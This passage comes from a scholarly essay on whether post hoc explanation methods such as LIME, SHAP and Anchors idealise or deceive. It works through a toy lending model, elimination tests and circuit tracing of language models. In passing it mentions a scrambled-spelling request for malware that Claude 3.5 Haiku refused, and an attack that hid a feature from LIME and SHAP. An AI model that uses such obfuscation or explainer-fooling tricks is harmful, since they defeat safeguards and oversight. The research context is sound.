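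Sullivan and Khalifa have the better argument about what justifies trust in an idealised model. The size of the correction terms is evidence of whether the gas law is accurate for a particular container, but how easy the law is to understand is not. Elgin and Potochnik explain more convincingly why scientists don't replace the law with the full series. Potochnik agrees that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy, so this part of the dispute is largely about whether ease of understanding counts as a gain in knowledge.

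Sullivan and Khalifa, and Strevens, face a harder problem because they need to separate a model's true parts from its false ones. Collin Rice's *Models Don't Decompose That Way* identifies three assumptions behind this separation. The relevant causes in the world must be separable from the irrelevant ones, the accurate parts of the model must be separable from the inaccurate ones, and the accurate parts must match the relevant causes. The gas law nearly meets these conditions at low density, where physicists can add the neglected forces back one term at a time. In the bat model, the infinite population is built into the calculation of how strategies spread, so biologists cannot delete it and inspect what remains. They can simulate finite populations of different sizes to see whether sharing still evolves, but that tests the model's conclusion as a whole and does not isolate a true part of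 the original model.

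## Whether explanation methods produce idealised models

The gas law and the bat model are partly false, yet scientists learn from them. In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher argued that people can learn about black boxes in the same way from the linear models that LIME fits. Critics of post hoc methods reply that these linear models only make people feel that they understand.

### The rationalisation objection

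In 2021 Boris Babic and colleagues argued that the law should not require post hoc explanations for neural networks in health care, and that regulators should insist on reliable performance instead. The reasons an explanation method gives, they wrote, are not necessarily the actual reasons for the black box's output, or causally related to it. This resembles what psychologists call rationalisation, in which people act for one reason and afterwards give another. Babic and colleagues called the apparent benefit of such explanations "fool's gold" and the result "ersatz understanding", because people falsely believe they understand the black box better.

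*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) mentions that some methods produce reassuring explanations even for untrained networks, which seems to support the critics. In Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation checks, however, guided backpropagation had this problem and plain gradients did not, so the finding counts against particular methods more than against post hoc explanation as a whole.

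Fleisher draws on Rudin and on Babic and colleagues to state what he calls the rationalisation objection:

1. An explanation model does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different output.
3. If an explanation model has both of these defects, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore explanation models do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

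Mathematicians normally say that two models compute the same function if they always give the same outputs, which would make the first two premises almost identical. Fleisher seems to mean the method of calculation by "function", since LIME's model is linear and a deep network is not.

The conclusion is milder than what the critics wrote. It is only that the understanding is too slight to be useful, not that it is fake, and Fleisher chose this version because it is easier to defend. He accepts that explanation models calculate differently from the black box and make errors, but he denies that these defects make significant understanding unlikely. The objection applies to LIME but not to verified sufficient reasons and counterfactuals.

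### Fleisher's case for LIME

Fleisher holds that a person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it. The explanation must contain information about the relevant causal patterns, an idea he takes from Potochnik. A feature counts as a cause if changing it alone changes the output across a range of circumstances. To grasp the explanation, she must accept it and be able to use that information. Understanding also comes in degrees. A student who learns Newtonian mechanics gains some understanding of why objects fall, but a physicist who knows relativity understands it better.

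Fleisher then describes three benefits of idealisation in science and argues that LIME's distortions have them too. The most obvious is simplicity. Anyone with enough time could calculate a LIME model's output with pen and paper, and most readers see only a bar chart or a picture with the unimportant parts greyed out. Fleisher admits that a plainly wrong model can also be simple, so he values simplicity only when the model succeeds in other ways, such as making useful predictions.

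An idealisation can also indicate what makes no difference. The ideal gas law sets the interactions between molecules to zero, which shows that a physicist can ignore them in ordinary conditions. LIME similarly gives many features a weight of zero. Fleisher cites an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which LIME showed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background rather than by the animals.

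The remaining benefit is focus. The bat model omits genetic drift, which may well matter, so that biologists can see the effect of reciprocity. LIME leaves out factors that affect the black box so that users can see the ones they care about. In particular, it concentrates on inputs close to the original. Fleisher thinks this suits people who want to act on an explanation, because they are more likely to make small changes. A loan applicant would find it more useful to hear that a small rise in income would change the decision than to hear that an enormous change in her existing loans would.

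He treats these benefits as signs that a distortion is a useful idealisation, though not as proof.

### How a useful-looking explanation can mislead

The lender's applicant with no steady income, no clean record and no home shows how far these signs can be trusted. Suppose an analyst uses LIME to explain her result, and LIME creates variants of her by flipping some of her answers. Each flipped answer multiplies a variant's weight by ρ, a number between 0 and 1, so a small ρ means a narrow neighbourhood. If the analyst explains her score, the fitted coefficients are

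3ρ/(1 + ρ) for income, the same for record, and 2 for home.

If the analyst instead explains the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the values are ρ/(1 + ρ) each for income and record, and 0 for home.

| ρ | Score: income, record, home | Decision: income, record, home |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27, 0.27, 2 | 0.09, 0.09, 0 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0 |
| 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

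When LIME explains the score, home ranks first however wide the neighbourhood is. If the analyst allows only one feature, LIME keeps home and sets income and record to zero. This explanation is simple, treats two features as unimportant, and focuses on a single pattern. The pattern is real, since a home would add exactly 2 points, and the explanation gives the right score for everyone who differs from her in at most one answer. But the lender would refuse her again if she bought a home, whereas a steady income and a clean record together would get her the loan.

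When LIME explains the decision, it correctly gives home a zero, because home never changes a decision. Fleisher could fairly say that LIME works here once the analyst chooses the output the applicant is asking about. But the explanation of her score also had all three signs, so she could not have used them to decide which explanation to rely on.

Focusing on small changes does not help her either. As ρ approaches zero, the decision coefficients for income and record also approach zero, because neither change alone would get her approved. She needs to make both changes at once, which cannot be seen in a very narrow neighbourhood.

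### What users know about the distortions

Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree with Fleisher that a simplified model of a neural network can in principle provide genuine understanding. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) But they see an important difference from ordinary science, where scientists choose what to leave out of a model and so have a reasonable idea of how much each omission matters. Nobody knows how a deep network transforms its inputs, so they think we can't tell how an explanation simplifies it, or when the omitted features might become important.

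This contrast is real, but they overstate it. LIME's designers chose a linear form and a limit on the number of features, so a user knows in advance that the explanation leaves out interactions. But she doesn't know which interactions are missing or how large they are. She also can't choose which features get a weight of zero, because that depends on the fit.

LIME may give a feature zero weight because the black box ignores it, or because it matters a little less than the features LIME kept. The feature may also matter only in combination with another feature, or only when it changes a lot. The explanation looks the same in all these cases.

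This is a problem for the comparison with flagging. Fleisher says a flag works because its value is so blatantly false that a competent user will not take it literally. For example, no biologist believes there are infinitely many bats. But a weight of zero looks like a finding, and a user who takes it literally will conclude that the black box ignores the feature.

An analyst can partly make up for this by adding a term for each pair of features to the linear model and checking whether the fit improves, much as physicists judge the gas law by the size of its correction terms. For the lender, adding income × record removes the error completely. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 190 for 20 features to 124,750 for 500, and pairwise terms still miss interactions among three or more features.

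Black boxes are also easier to test than many of the things scientists model. Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of vampire bats with a smaller population, but anyone with access to a black box can run it on altered inputs. Oh makes a similar comparison with human experts, who often can't access the thinking behind their own judgements, while researchers can examine an AI system systematically. With 20 yes/no features there are about a million possible inputs, so a computer could easily check a zero weight against all of them. With 50 features, a computer running the model a million times a second would need about 36 years, so the analyst would have to rely on a sample.

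These checks help only people who can run the model, and Oh limits his defence to models open to researchers. A loan applicant who receives a bar chart from the lender is much closer to the situation Knoks and Raleigh describe. They also discuss a related argument about medicine by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma. A layperson who sees an appealing heatmap may come to believe that it represents how the network reached its output, but she has no good reason to believe this, because the explanation method may be as opaque to her as the network.

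In other work, Durán compares typical post hoc explanations to Ptolemy's astronomy, which accounted for the apparent backward motion of the planets but wrongly placed the Earth at the centre. A model can fit the observations and still be wrong about what produces them. The comparison suits a surrogate fitted only to past outputs, such as ProPublica's regression on COMPAS scores when read as an account of how COMPAS works. It suits LIME less well, because LIME changes the inputs and records the resulting outputs, whereas astronomers could only observe the planets.

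This also answers part of Babic and colleagues' complaint. If changing one feature alone changes the output, that feature is causally related to the output, even if the explanation is inaccurate in other ways.

### Páez on toy surrogate models

Andrés Páez also defends approximate models of black boxes, but without claiming that they explain. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* argues that research should aim at understanding, which is less closely tied to truth. As Knoks and Raleigh summarise his view, explanations must be true, so black boxes cannot have them in the traditional sense. People can still use an approximate model to understand the system as a whole, much as an engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand how a bridge collapsed.

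Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, applies this to global surrogates that non-experts can follow, such as short rule lists and small decision trees. He denies that these are Galilean idealisations. Scientists hope to remove a Galilean distortion one day, but restoring every detail to a surrogate would reproduce the black box. He also denies that they are minimalist idealisations, which he calls Aristotelian. A minimalist model has to identify the factors that really make a difference, whereas many surrogates can be equally accurate while relying on different features. Páez says this is possible because there is no known ground truth that they must match.

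That last step seems mistaken. A surrogate's ground truth is the black box's behaviour, so an analyst can test the surrogate by running the black box. Páez supports his point with a passage by Benjamin Letham, Rudin and colleagues about the many good models that can predict strokes, but their rule lists predict patients' outcomes directly and do not imitate a black box. Different models may well fit a fixed set of medical records equally well, but an analyst who can run a black box can create cases on which two surrogates disagree and check which one matches it.

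Páez goes too far when he says that no toy surrogate can be a minimalist idealisation, though he is right about some surrogates for the lender. "Approve anyone with a steady income" and "approve anyone with a clean record" each match six of the eight decisions, but each leaves out a factor that matters, so neither is a minimalist idealisation. "Approve anyone with a steady income and a clean record" matches all eight decisions and leaves out only home ownership, which never changes a decision, so it meets the minimalist standard.

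His argument doesn't refute Fleisher in any case. Fleisher relies mainly on Potochnik, who allows scientists to distort even factors that make a difference.

Páez proposes judging a toy surrogate by what people can do with it. In his view, a user understands the black box if she can tell how combinations of inputs affect its output and can connect those inputs to things she recognises in the world. The surrogate must approximate the black box reasonably well, and researchers must have tested whether its intended users can follow it. One of his examples is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest predicting diabetes risk. In their user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a rule list.

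By this standard, Páez is much less optimistic than Fleisher about local methods such as LIME. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he argues that they show users which features mattered for one output but not why. He cites a 2020 experiment by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues in which saliency maps gave people very limited help in predicting a network's output for new images. Fleisher's definition of grasping an explanation requires the ability to use it, so even by his account, someone who sees a saliency map and still cannot predict the network's output may not have understood much.

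But general rules don't always do better. In a 2021 experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, which Páez also cites, rules helped people identify the factor behind a system's advice but didn't help them predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactuals alone helped with neither task. These results support Páez's demand for user tests more than his preference for global surrogates.

Páez also thinks that describing a neural network's calculation as a causal process is only an analogy, because the calculation is mathematical. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, likewise interprets explainable AI in non-causal terms. This is not a serious objection to Fleisher, because his causal patterns concern what happens to the output when someone changes an input and don't require physical processes inside the network. Páez suggests that an account of this kind would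 suit machine learning better than one based on physical mechanisms. If the word "causal" still seems wrong, Fleisher could speak of patterns of dependence and keep the rest of his argument.

### Understanding without complete truth

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe a dilemma about neural networks. An accurate account of a network is too complicated for people to use, while a simple account is false, and it is puzzling how a false explanation could help anyone. They suggest requiring truth for explanations but not for understanding. Researchers could then gain some understanding from simplified models while they wait for a true explanation.

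They borrow a qualification from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig. People who use a false model need not believe anything false, as long as they know where the model is wrong. Suppose two people use the lender's global surrogate. One knows that its scores may be off by 0.75 points, and the other takes them as exact. For the applicant with an income and a clean record but no home, the surrogate gives 2.25 points. The first person concludes that the decision is uncertain, and the second wrongly concludes that the lender refused her.

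Beisbart and Räz acknowledge that their solution fails if understanding just means knowing an explanation, as some philosophers hold. The dilemma also leaves out statements that are true but incomplete, so it applies mainly to people who want a simple account of everything a network does.

Oh turns Kvanvig's qualification into a condition, bounded factivity, on post hoc explanations. An explanation may simplify, but it should be true within limits its author states openly, and researchers should test its predictions. His main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who used attribution methods on networks that analysed images of pancreatic tissue. The best network relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on the beta cells that researchers usually emphasise. The explanations also suggested that fat cells might be involved. Klein and colleagues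 then measured the tissue and, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, found that the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes.

The study shows that post hoc explanations can lead scientists to a worthwhile hypothesis. It is weaker evidence that the explanations were faithful to the network, because the support for the finding about fat cells came from the tissue measurements. An unfaithful heatmap could have prompted the same measurements by luck. Oh is mostly concerned with understanding the world and Fleisher with understanding the black box, and success at one does not guarantee the other.

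Oh also compares a post hoc explanation with an interpretable model. Both are simplifications, he argues, so someone who accepts an interpretable model's imperfect match with the world should be willing to accept an explanation's imperfect match with a black box. This overlooks that a lender's readable formula accurately describes how the lender decided even when it wrongly predicts who will repay, whereas a surrogate may not accurately describe how a black box decided.

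Bounded factivity is a sensible requirement, but it is still hard to apply. Oh admits that he has not turned it into measurable criteria, and he does not say how tight the limits must be.

### What remains after Fleisher's defence

Much of the recent work focuses more on how to check an explanation than on whether a false one can ever help. Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that explanation methods can contribute to genuine scientific understanding when properly embedded in research, but that their outputs should be testable. Oh and Jin want outside support for any hypothesis about the world that comes from an explanation, but they leave open what good support would consist of.

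*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) borrows a standard from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a scientific theory need not be literally true if it fits what we can observe. How demanding this standard is for a black box depends on which observations count. The false rule about phone contracts fitted all the lender's past decisions, so the standard is useful only if analysts deliberately look for new inputs on which the explanation might fail.

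Fleisher's own claims are modest. His conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* describes explanation models as idealised representations "when things go well", and adds that the right idealisation depends on the black box and the audience. He concedes that explanation models may lack good support in many of their current uses, because methods often disagree and some can be manipulated, and that successful uses may be relatively rare. His later talk *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023) calls disagreement one of the biggest problems for these methods.

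His defence therefore refutes the claim that a simplified, imperfectly faithful model cannot provide significant understanding. It does not show that LIME or any other method provides such understanding in a given case. Sullivan, who also compares explanation methods with idealisations, argues that the leading methods often fail to. For the applicant with no income, no clean record and no home, LIME gave a misleading answer about her score and a useful one about the decision. Knowing whether LIME produces idealisations would not have helped her tell the two apart.

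## A test for separating idealisation from deception

That applicant needed a way to check one particular explanation, and Sullivan designed the SIDEs framework ("separating idealisation from deceptive explanations") for this purpose. An analyst takes an explanation method through five stages, and the method fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages do not fit together.

### The five stages

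The analyst first identifies the purpose of the explanation in its particular setting, which might be to help someone understand the model, expose bias, comply with a law or show an applicant what to change. The same word can refer to two purposes. Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME as a way to establish trust, but a patient may trust a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, while other people trust a decision only once they understand the reasoning behind it.

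The next part of the test is the idealisation practice, meaning the kind of distortion the method introduces and the justification for it. Sullivan's working hypothesis is that explanation methods aim at what Strevens describes as minimalist idealisation, which allows them to distort a factor only if it makes no difference to the output.

Each practice is guided by values, called its ideals. For minimalist idealisation, these are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers. Rules turn these ideals into tests that an explanation can pass or fail.

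The last stage concerns what the user sees. The ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate. Most people who receive an explanation of a machine-learning model lack comparable knowledge, so Sullivan wants user studies to check whether they understand the explanation's purpose and limits.

Stages that are sound on their own can still be incompatible. For example, a lender could present correct Shapley values clearly, but those values would serve the wrong purpose for an applicant who wants to know why the lender approved her.

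### Map, elimination and prob

Sullivan offers three candidate rules for the minimalist standard. In the table, b is the black box, e is the explanation model, X is the full set of input features, Iₑ is the set of features that e treats as irrelevant, and t is a threshold.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| map | for all x: b(x) = e(x) | the explanation gives the same output as the model for every input |
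| elimination | for all Y ⊂ Iₑ: b(X − Y) = b(X) | removing any features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged |
| prob | for all x: P(rule(x)) > t | another rule, such as map, holds with a probability above the threshold |

The applicant with all three features scores 5. "Approved for income and record" implies that her home is irrelevant. Without the home she has 3 points, which is enough for approval, so the explanation passes elimination. "Approved for owning a home" cites the feature with the largest Shapley value and implies that the other two are irrelevant. Without her income she has 2 points and the lender refuses her, so this explanation fails.

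Map applies only to explanations that give an output for everyone. "Approve if income and record" matches the lender's decision for all eight applicants. "Approve if home" matches only four, because it approves three homeowners the lender refuses and refuses one applicant the lender approves.

The Shapley values led to the wrong reason because they described her score rather than the decision. If the analyst codes the decision as 1 or 0 and explains that, income and record each get a value of 0.5 and home gets 0. But even when Shapley values explain the decision, an irrelevant feature can get the largest absolute value, as one does for a decision tree in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023).

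### The case against LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

Sullivan concludes that all three kinds of method run a considerable risk of failing the minimalist standard. She cites a 2019 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box and LIME often scored lower. She thinks even 80% agreement may be too low to show that an explanation has found what caused a decision.

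She knew of no experiment on elimination and relied on indirect evidence. Dylan Slack and colleagues hid a model's most important feature from LIME and SHAP, and Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues found such methods highly sensitive to small changes in the input. These results show that the methods can fail elimination, but not how often they fail on a model that wasn't built to fool them.

Defenders of counterfactuals say these explanations cannot be false, because they come from running the black box. Sullivan replies that the method still chooses which counterfactuals to present, and so relies on some notion of which differences matter. Most of her criticism concerns counterfactuals used as advice, which would have to reflect causes in the world. Counterfactuals are harder to fault as explanations of a decision. "You would have been refused without a steady income" is true of the applicant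 with all three features, and it does not mean that her record was irrelevant, so there is nothing to test by elimination.

The map rule also seems too strict, since the ideal gas law, which Sullivan treats as an exemplary success, would narrowly fail it. To be usable, the rule needs a stated margin of error and range of inputs. LIME's range is the neighbourhood of one input, so poor agreement across all inputs is weak evidence against LIME.

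Sullivan acknowledges that the verdict also depends on the working hypothesis. Fleisher's defence relies on Potochnik's looser standard, so a method could break Sullivan's rules and still produce idealisations in Fleisher's sense.

### Direct tests of elimination

Five years earlier, the formal logic researchers Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) had tested elimination under a different name in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They trained boosted trees on five datasets and explained each distinct case with LIME and with Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors that produces a short rule instead of weights. They then used a solver to search every possible input for one that shared the features named in the explanation but got a different prediction.

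In a small example, a model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors attributes this to four features, including its lack of hair and fins. A toad in the same data shares all four features, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The table gives the share of explanations that failed in this way.

| Dataset | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Online loans | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Census income | 61.3% | 80.5% |
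| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% |
| Prison releases in North Carolina | 94.1% | 99.4% |

Many of the Anchors rules were too short. On the German credit data they included 2.2 of the 21 features on average, while even the smallest explanations that guaranteed the prediction averaged 6.3. LIME's explanations often included the wrong features, even though Ignatiev and colleagues allowed them as many features as an explanation they had proved sufficient.

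The test is strict because a single input can make an explanation fail, even if that input could never occur, such as an unmarried husband. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted rules from each dataset, such as "husbands are married", and repeated the test without the combinations that the rules forbid. Across 62 versions of 24 datasets, the share of explanations that passed rose sharply.

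| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

On this evidence, Sullivan was right to suspect LIME. SHAP does much better once the impossible cases are excluded, though its explanations were often longer than necessary.

### What counts as removing a feature

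The result of an elimination test depends on the baseline. For the applicant with all three features, removing a feature meant changing its answer to "no". For an applicant with no income, no clean record and no home, that change makes no difference, so every explanation of her refusal passes, including "refused for not owning a home". If removing a feature means changing its answer to "yes" instead, that explanation fails, because an income and a clean record would get her the loan even without a home.

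The choice matters just as much for real networks. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) used Anchors to explain a network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations kept about 9% of the pixels. These pixels preserved the prediction in 97.5% of cases when the other pixels could change only slightly, 91.1% when the others took random values, and 16.1% when the others all turned black. A few scattered pixels on a black background look unlike anything in the training data, and Bassan and colleagues warn that such inputs can make the test misleading.

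They suggest training a network to output a sufficient set of pixels along with each prediction. A network they trained for the black background passed that version of the test 96.5% of the time, but it had to keep 24% of the pixels, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points.

Excluding impossible combinations, as Yu and colleagues did, creates a different problem. Suppose again that people have a phone contract if and only if they have a clean record. The explanation "approved for income and phone contract" should fail, because the lender never asks about phones. An applicant with a phone contract and a poor record would show that it is wrong, but the analyst has excluded her as impossible.

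Yu and colleagues give a starker example. A model outputs yes when at least two of three features are present, and everyone who lacks the third feature has the other two. Lacking the third feature is therefore a sufficient reason for a yes, even though having it could only help. An analyst who wants to know which features the model uses has to include combinations of features that no real person has. Someone who only wants to know how the model treats real people can leave those combinations out, provided the rules that exclude them are correct. The average rule in Yu and colleagues' work held for about 99% of new cases, but each dataset had about 2,000 rules, so many real people may break at least one.

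### Explanations that pass without being informative

The explanation "Approved for income, record and home" treats no feature as irrelevant, so it passes the elimination test automatically. Strevens would reject it because he also wants an explanation to contain as few factors as possible. The analyst should therefore also try dropping each named feature, which would show that home is unnecessary.

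LIME and SHAP give each feature a weight, and researchers have to decide how small a weight makes a feature irrelevant. Ignatiev and colleagues kept as many features as a sufficient explanation contains, while Yu and colleagues kept every feature whose weight supported the decision. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (2026) used ten features for LIME, more than in any explanation from the two methods it was compared with. A longer list of features passes more easily, so a pass rate means little unless the researchers also report the cut-off.

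Map has a similar gap, because nobody can check every combination of answers when there are more than a few dozen features. An analyst who checked only past applicants would accept the rule about phone contracts, even though it names a feature the lender never uses.

Prob needs a justified threshold and also a source of randomness. For any one input, the explanation either matches the black box or does not, so a probability makes sense only if something varies, such as the choice of applicant or the values that replace removed features. Anchors uses the second option. In the form that Sarpong and Commey give, its rule A must satisfy

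P( f(x′) = f(x) | A(x′) = 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ

so that among altered inputs x′ that fit the rule, the model f nearly always gives the same output as for the original input x. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, normally set δ at 0.05, for a precision of about 95%.

According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), explanations that allow exceptions can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest ones that always hold. But rules that allow exceptions can contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original Anchors experiments on income, reoffending and loans with four kinds of model, and in every case found rules that covered the same person but gave opposite predictions.

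*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves more generally that an Anchors rule with a precision below 100% is completely uninformative, by the paper's measure, if the black box might be a decision tree of any depth. Roughly, a deep enough tree can give any case its own tiny region, and that region could be one of the exceptions the rule allows. The rule becomes informative if its precision is exactly 100% or if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth.

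The threshold should at least exceed the agreement achieved by giving the same answer every time. If a lender refused 90% of applicants, always predicting refusal would match 90% of its decisions, which is more than the 85% agreement that Sullivan cites.

Beyond that, the threshold should depend on how much harm a wrong explanation would do. Sullivan thinks prob may suit engineers looking for faults in a model, because they can investigate a false lead and drop it. But a refused applicant wants the actual reason for her refusal, not the most probable one. If a lender sent 10,000 refusal letters and 95% of the explanations in them passed elimination, 500 people would get an explanation that failed.

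### Combining several methods

Sullivan's main remedy is to change the idealisation practice. An analyst could use LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together as a multiple-models idealisation, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. Each method would then need to capture only one aspect of the black box, and its rules could be less demanding. The combination would also be harder to fool, since Slack and colleagues found that an attack designed for LIME did not work on SHAP.

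She admits that this requires a rule for combining the results, which nobody has yet supplied. The obvious candidates work badly for the lender's applicant with all three features. Narrow LIME gives the applicant's features scores of 3, 3 and 2, and their Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and 2. The averages, 2.25, 2.25 and 2, don't measure what either method measures, and they still make the applicant's home look nearly as important to the decision as her income.

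The result of a vote among methods depends on which methods are included. With LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual, two of the three favour income or record over home. If integrated gradients replaces LIME, home wins two to one, because integrated gradients gives the same numbers as SHAP. The winning explanation would then be the one that fails elimination.

Weather forecasters can combine inconsistent models because the next day's weather shows which ones did well. An analyst with access to the black box can get similar feedback by running it on altered inputs. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues did this in *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2025) for models that predict whether an oil or gas prospect will succeed. They measured each highly ranked feature's necessity by how often changing it alone changed the prediction, and its sufficiency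 by how often giving its value to cases with the opposite prediction produced the original one.

For the lender's applicant, income has a necessity of 1, since losing it means refusal. Its sufficiency is 1/3, because two of the six refused applicants would be approved if they had an income. Home scores 0 on both measures, which settles the conflict between LIME and SHAP about her decision. On the prospect data, the features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest did not always have the highest scores. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend trying several methods and using the scores to decide which one suits a given model and task.

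This is better than voting, but it selects among explanations rather than combining them. It also changes one feature at a time, so for the applicant with no income, no record and no home, every feature has a necessity of 0.

Sullivan's remedy also risks letting analysts switch idealisation practices after a method fails. She warns against declaring success by inventing a new practice, and the same warning should apply to switching. If LIME fails the minimalist rules and an analyst moves it into a group with looser rules, its explanation of the applicant's score is no less misleading. The group must pass its own test, which requires a combining rule to define what is being tested.

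### Explanations chosen to please

Several methods also give the provider of an explanation more to choose from. Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for the danger that flexible methods let a provider show only the explanations that users find agreeable. Sullivan treats this as a failure at the final stage, even if the method satisfies every mathematical rule.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) also warns that poorly designed explanations can lead to wrong decisions and manipulation. Users' approval is a poor safeguard. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on designing explanations for a system that detects fake reviews, describes a dilemma in which people may find explanations that are faithful to the model opaque or arbitrary, while those modelled on human explanations seem useful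 and persuasive but may have little to do with what the model did.

A provider can please or reassure people even with explanations that are all true. For the lender's applicant with no income, no clean record and no home, either her income or her record is enough to explain the refusal, and each passes elimination under the strictest reading. A lender that expects complaints about errors in its repayment records could always cite income. The applicant would get a true and simple explanation, and might well approve of it in a satisfaction survey, but she would have no reason to check her record for a mistake. To detect this, a user study would have to ask people what would happen if only their income improved. Many would wrongly expect approval, and the lender could correct them by giving both reasons.

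## Approximate explanations of large language models

Tests that only compare outputs cannot distinguish a program that looks up the lender's scores in a stored table from one that calculates them by multiplying and adding. Researchers who have a language model's weights can also examine its internal states. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers use these states to try to work out which steps lead to an output. Their explanations are still post hoc and simplified, but they are about the computation itself, and researchers can test them by changing the internal states and observing what happens.

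### How a replacement model works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most are transformers, which contain two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. MLP neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

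At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the neurons with units that are easier to read. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict what every MLP in the model outputs. Its units are called features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". A feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. For each layer,

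MLP output = Σ (activation of feature i × output vector of feature i) + error

Training reduces the error but also penalises active features, so only a few are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%. For a small 18-layer research model, the lowest error was 11.5%.

A replacement model substitutes the transcoder's features for the original model's MLPs and leaves out the error terms. For the small model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The replacement is still a poor surrogate, partly because errors in early layers grow in later ones.

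To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add the errors back as fixed amounts and hold the attention patterns at their original values. This model's output matches the original's exactly, but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, only on that prompt, because the errors differ for every input.

Rudin's argument still applies to the readable part, which is simpler than the model and sometimes gives a different output. The version that includes the error terms is exact, but it can't replace the original model, because nobody can read those terms and computing them requires running the model.

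The explanation is an attribution graph, which shows how much each token, feature and error adds to later features and to the output. When Haiku completes "36+59=", for example, one path in the graph estimates the sum and another computes its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they produce 95.

### What the error terms show

An attribution graph shows how much of the explanation is missing for a particular prompt, which a surrogate's overall agreement rate does not. In one case, someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. They could see from the graph that they had failed, whereas a zero weight from LIME does not indicate whether the explanation has missed something.

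Physicists can calculate the correction terms for the ideal gas law in advance, but an error node only records the size of a gap afterward, and nobody can interpret that gap.

Two scores summarise the gaps in a graph. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output runs from the prompt entirely through readable features. The completeness score gives partial credit for paths that include some errors. For one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe later replications by researchers from five organisations. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training transcoders, reports scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

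*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. That is far above Anthropic's 50%, but the two figures don't show how much the method has improved, because the prompts came from the study's own tasks, while Anthropic had left out the easy cases.

The error nodes also account for only the first of several approximations. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, typically removing about 90% of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand and draw a diagram of the parts they find interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain.

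The labels can also be wrong. The researchers at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features at option B but did not show how the model had picked that option. In July 2025 the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, published a way to include attention in the graphs.

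### Interventions on the original model

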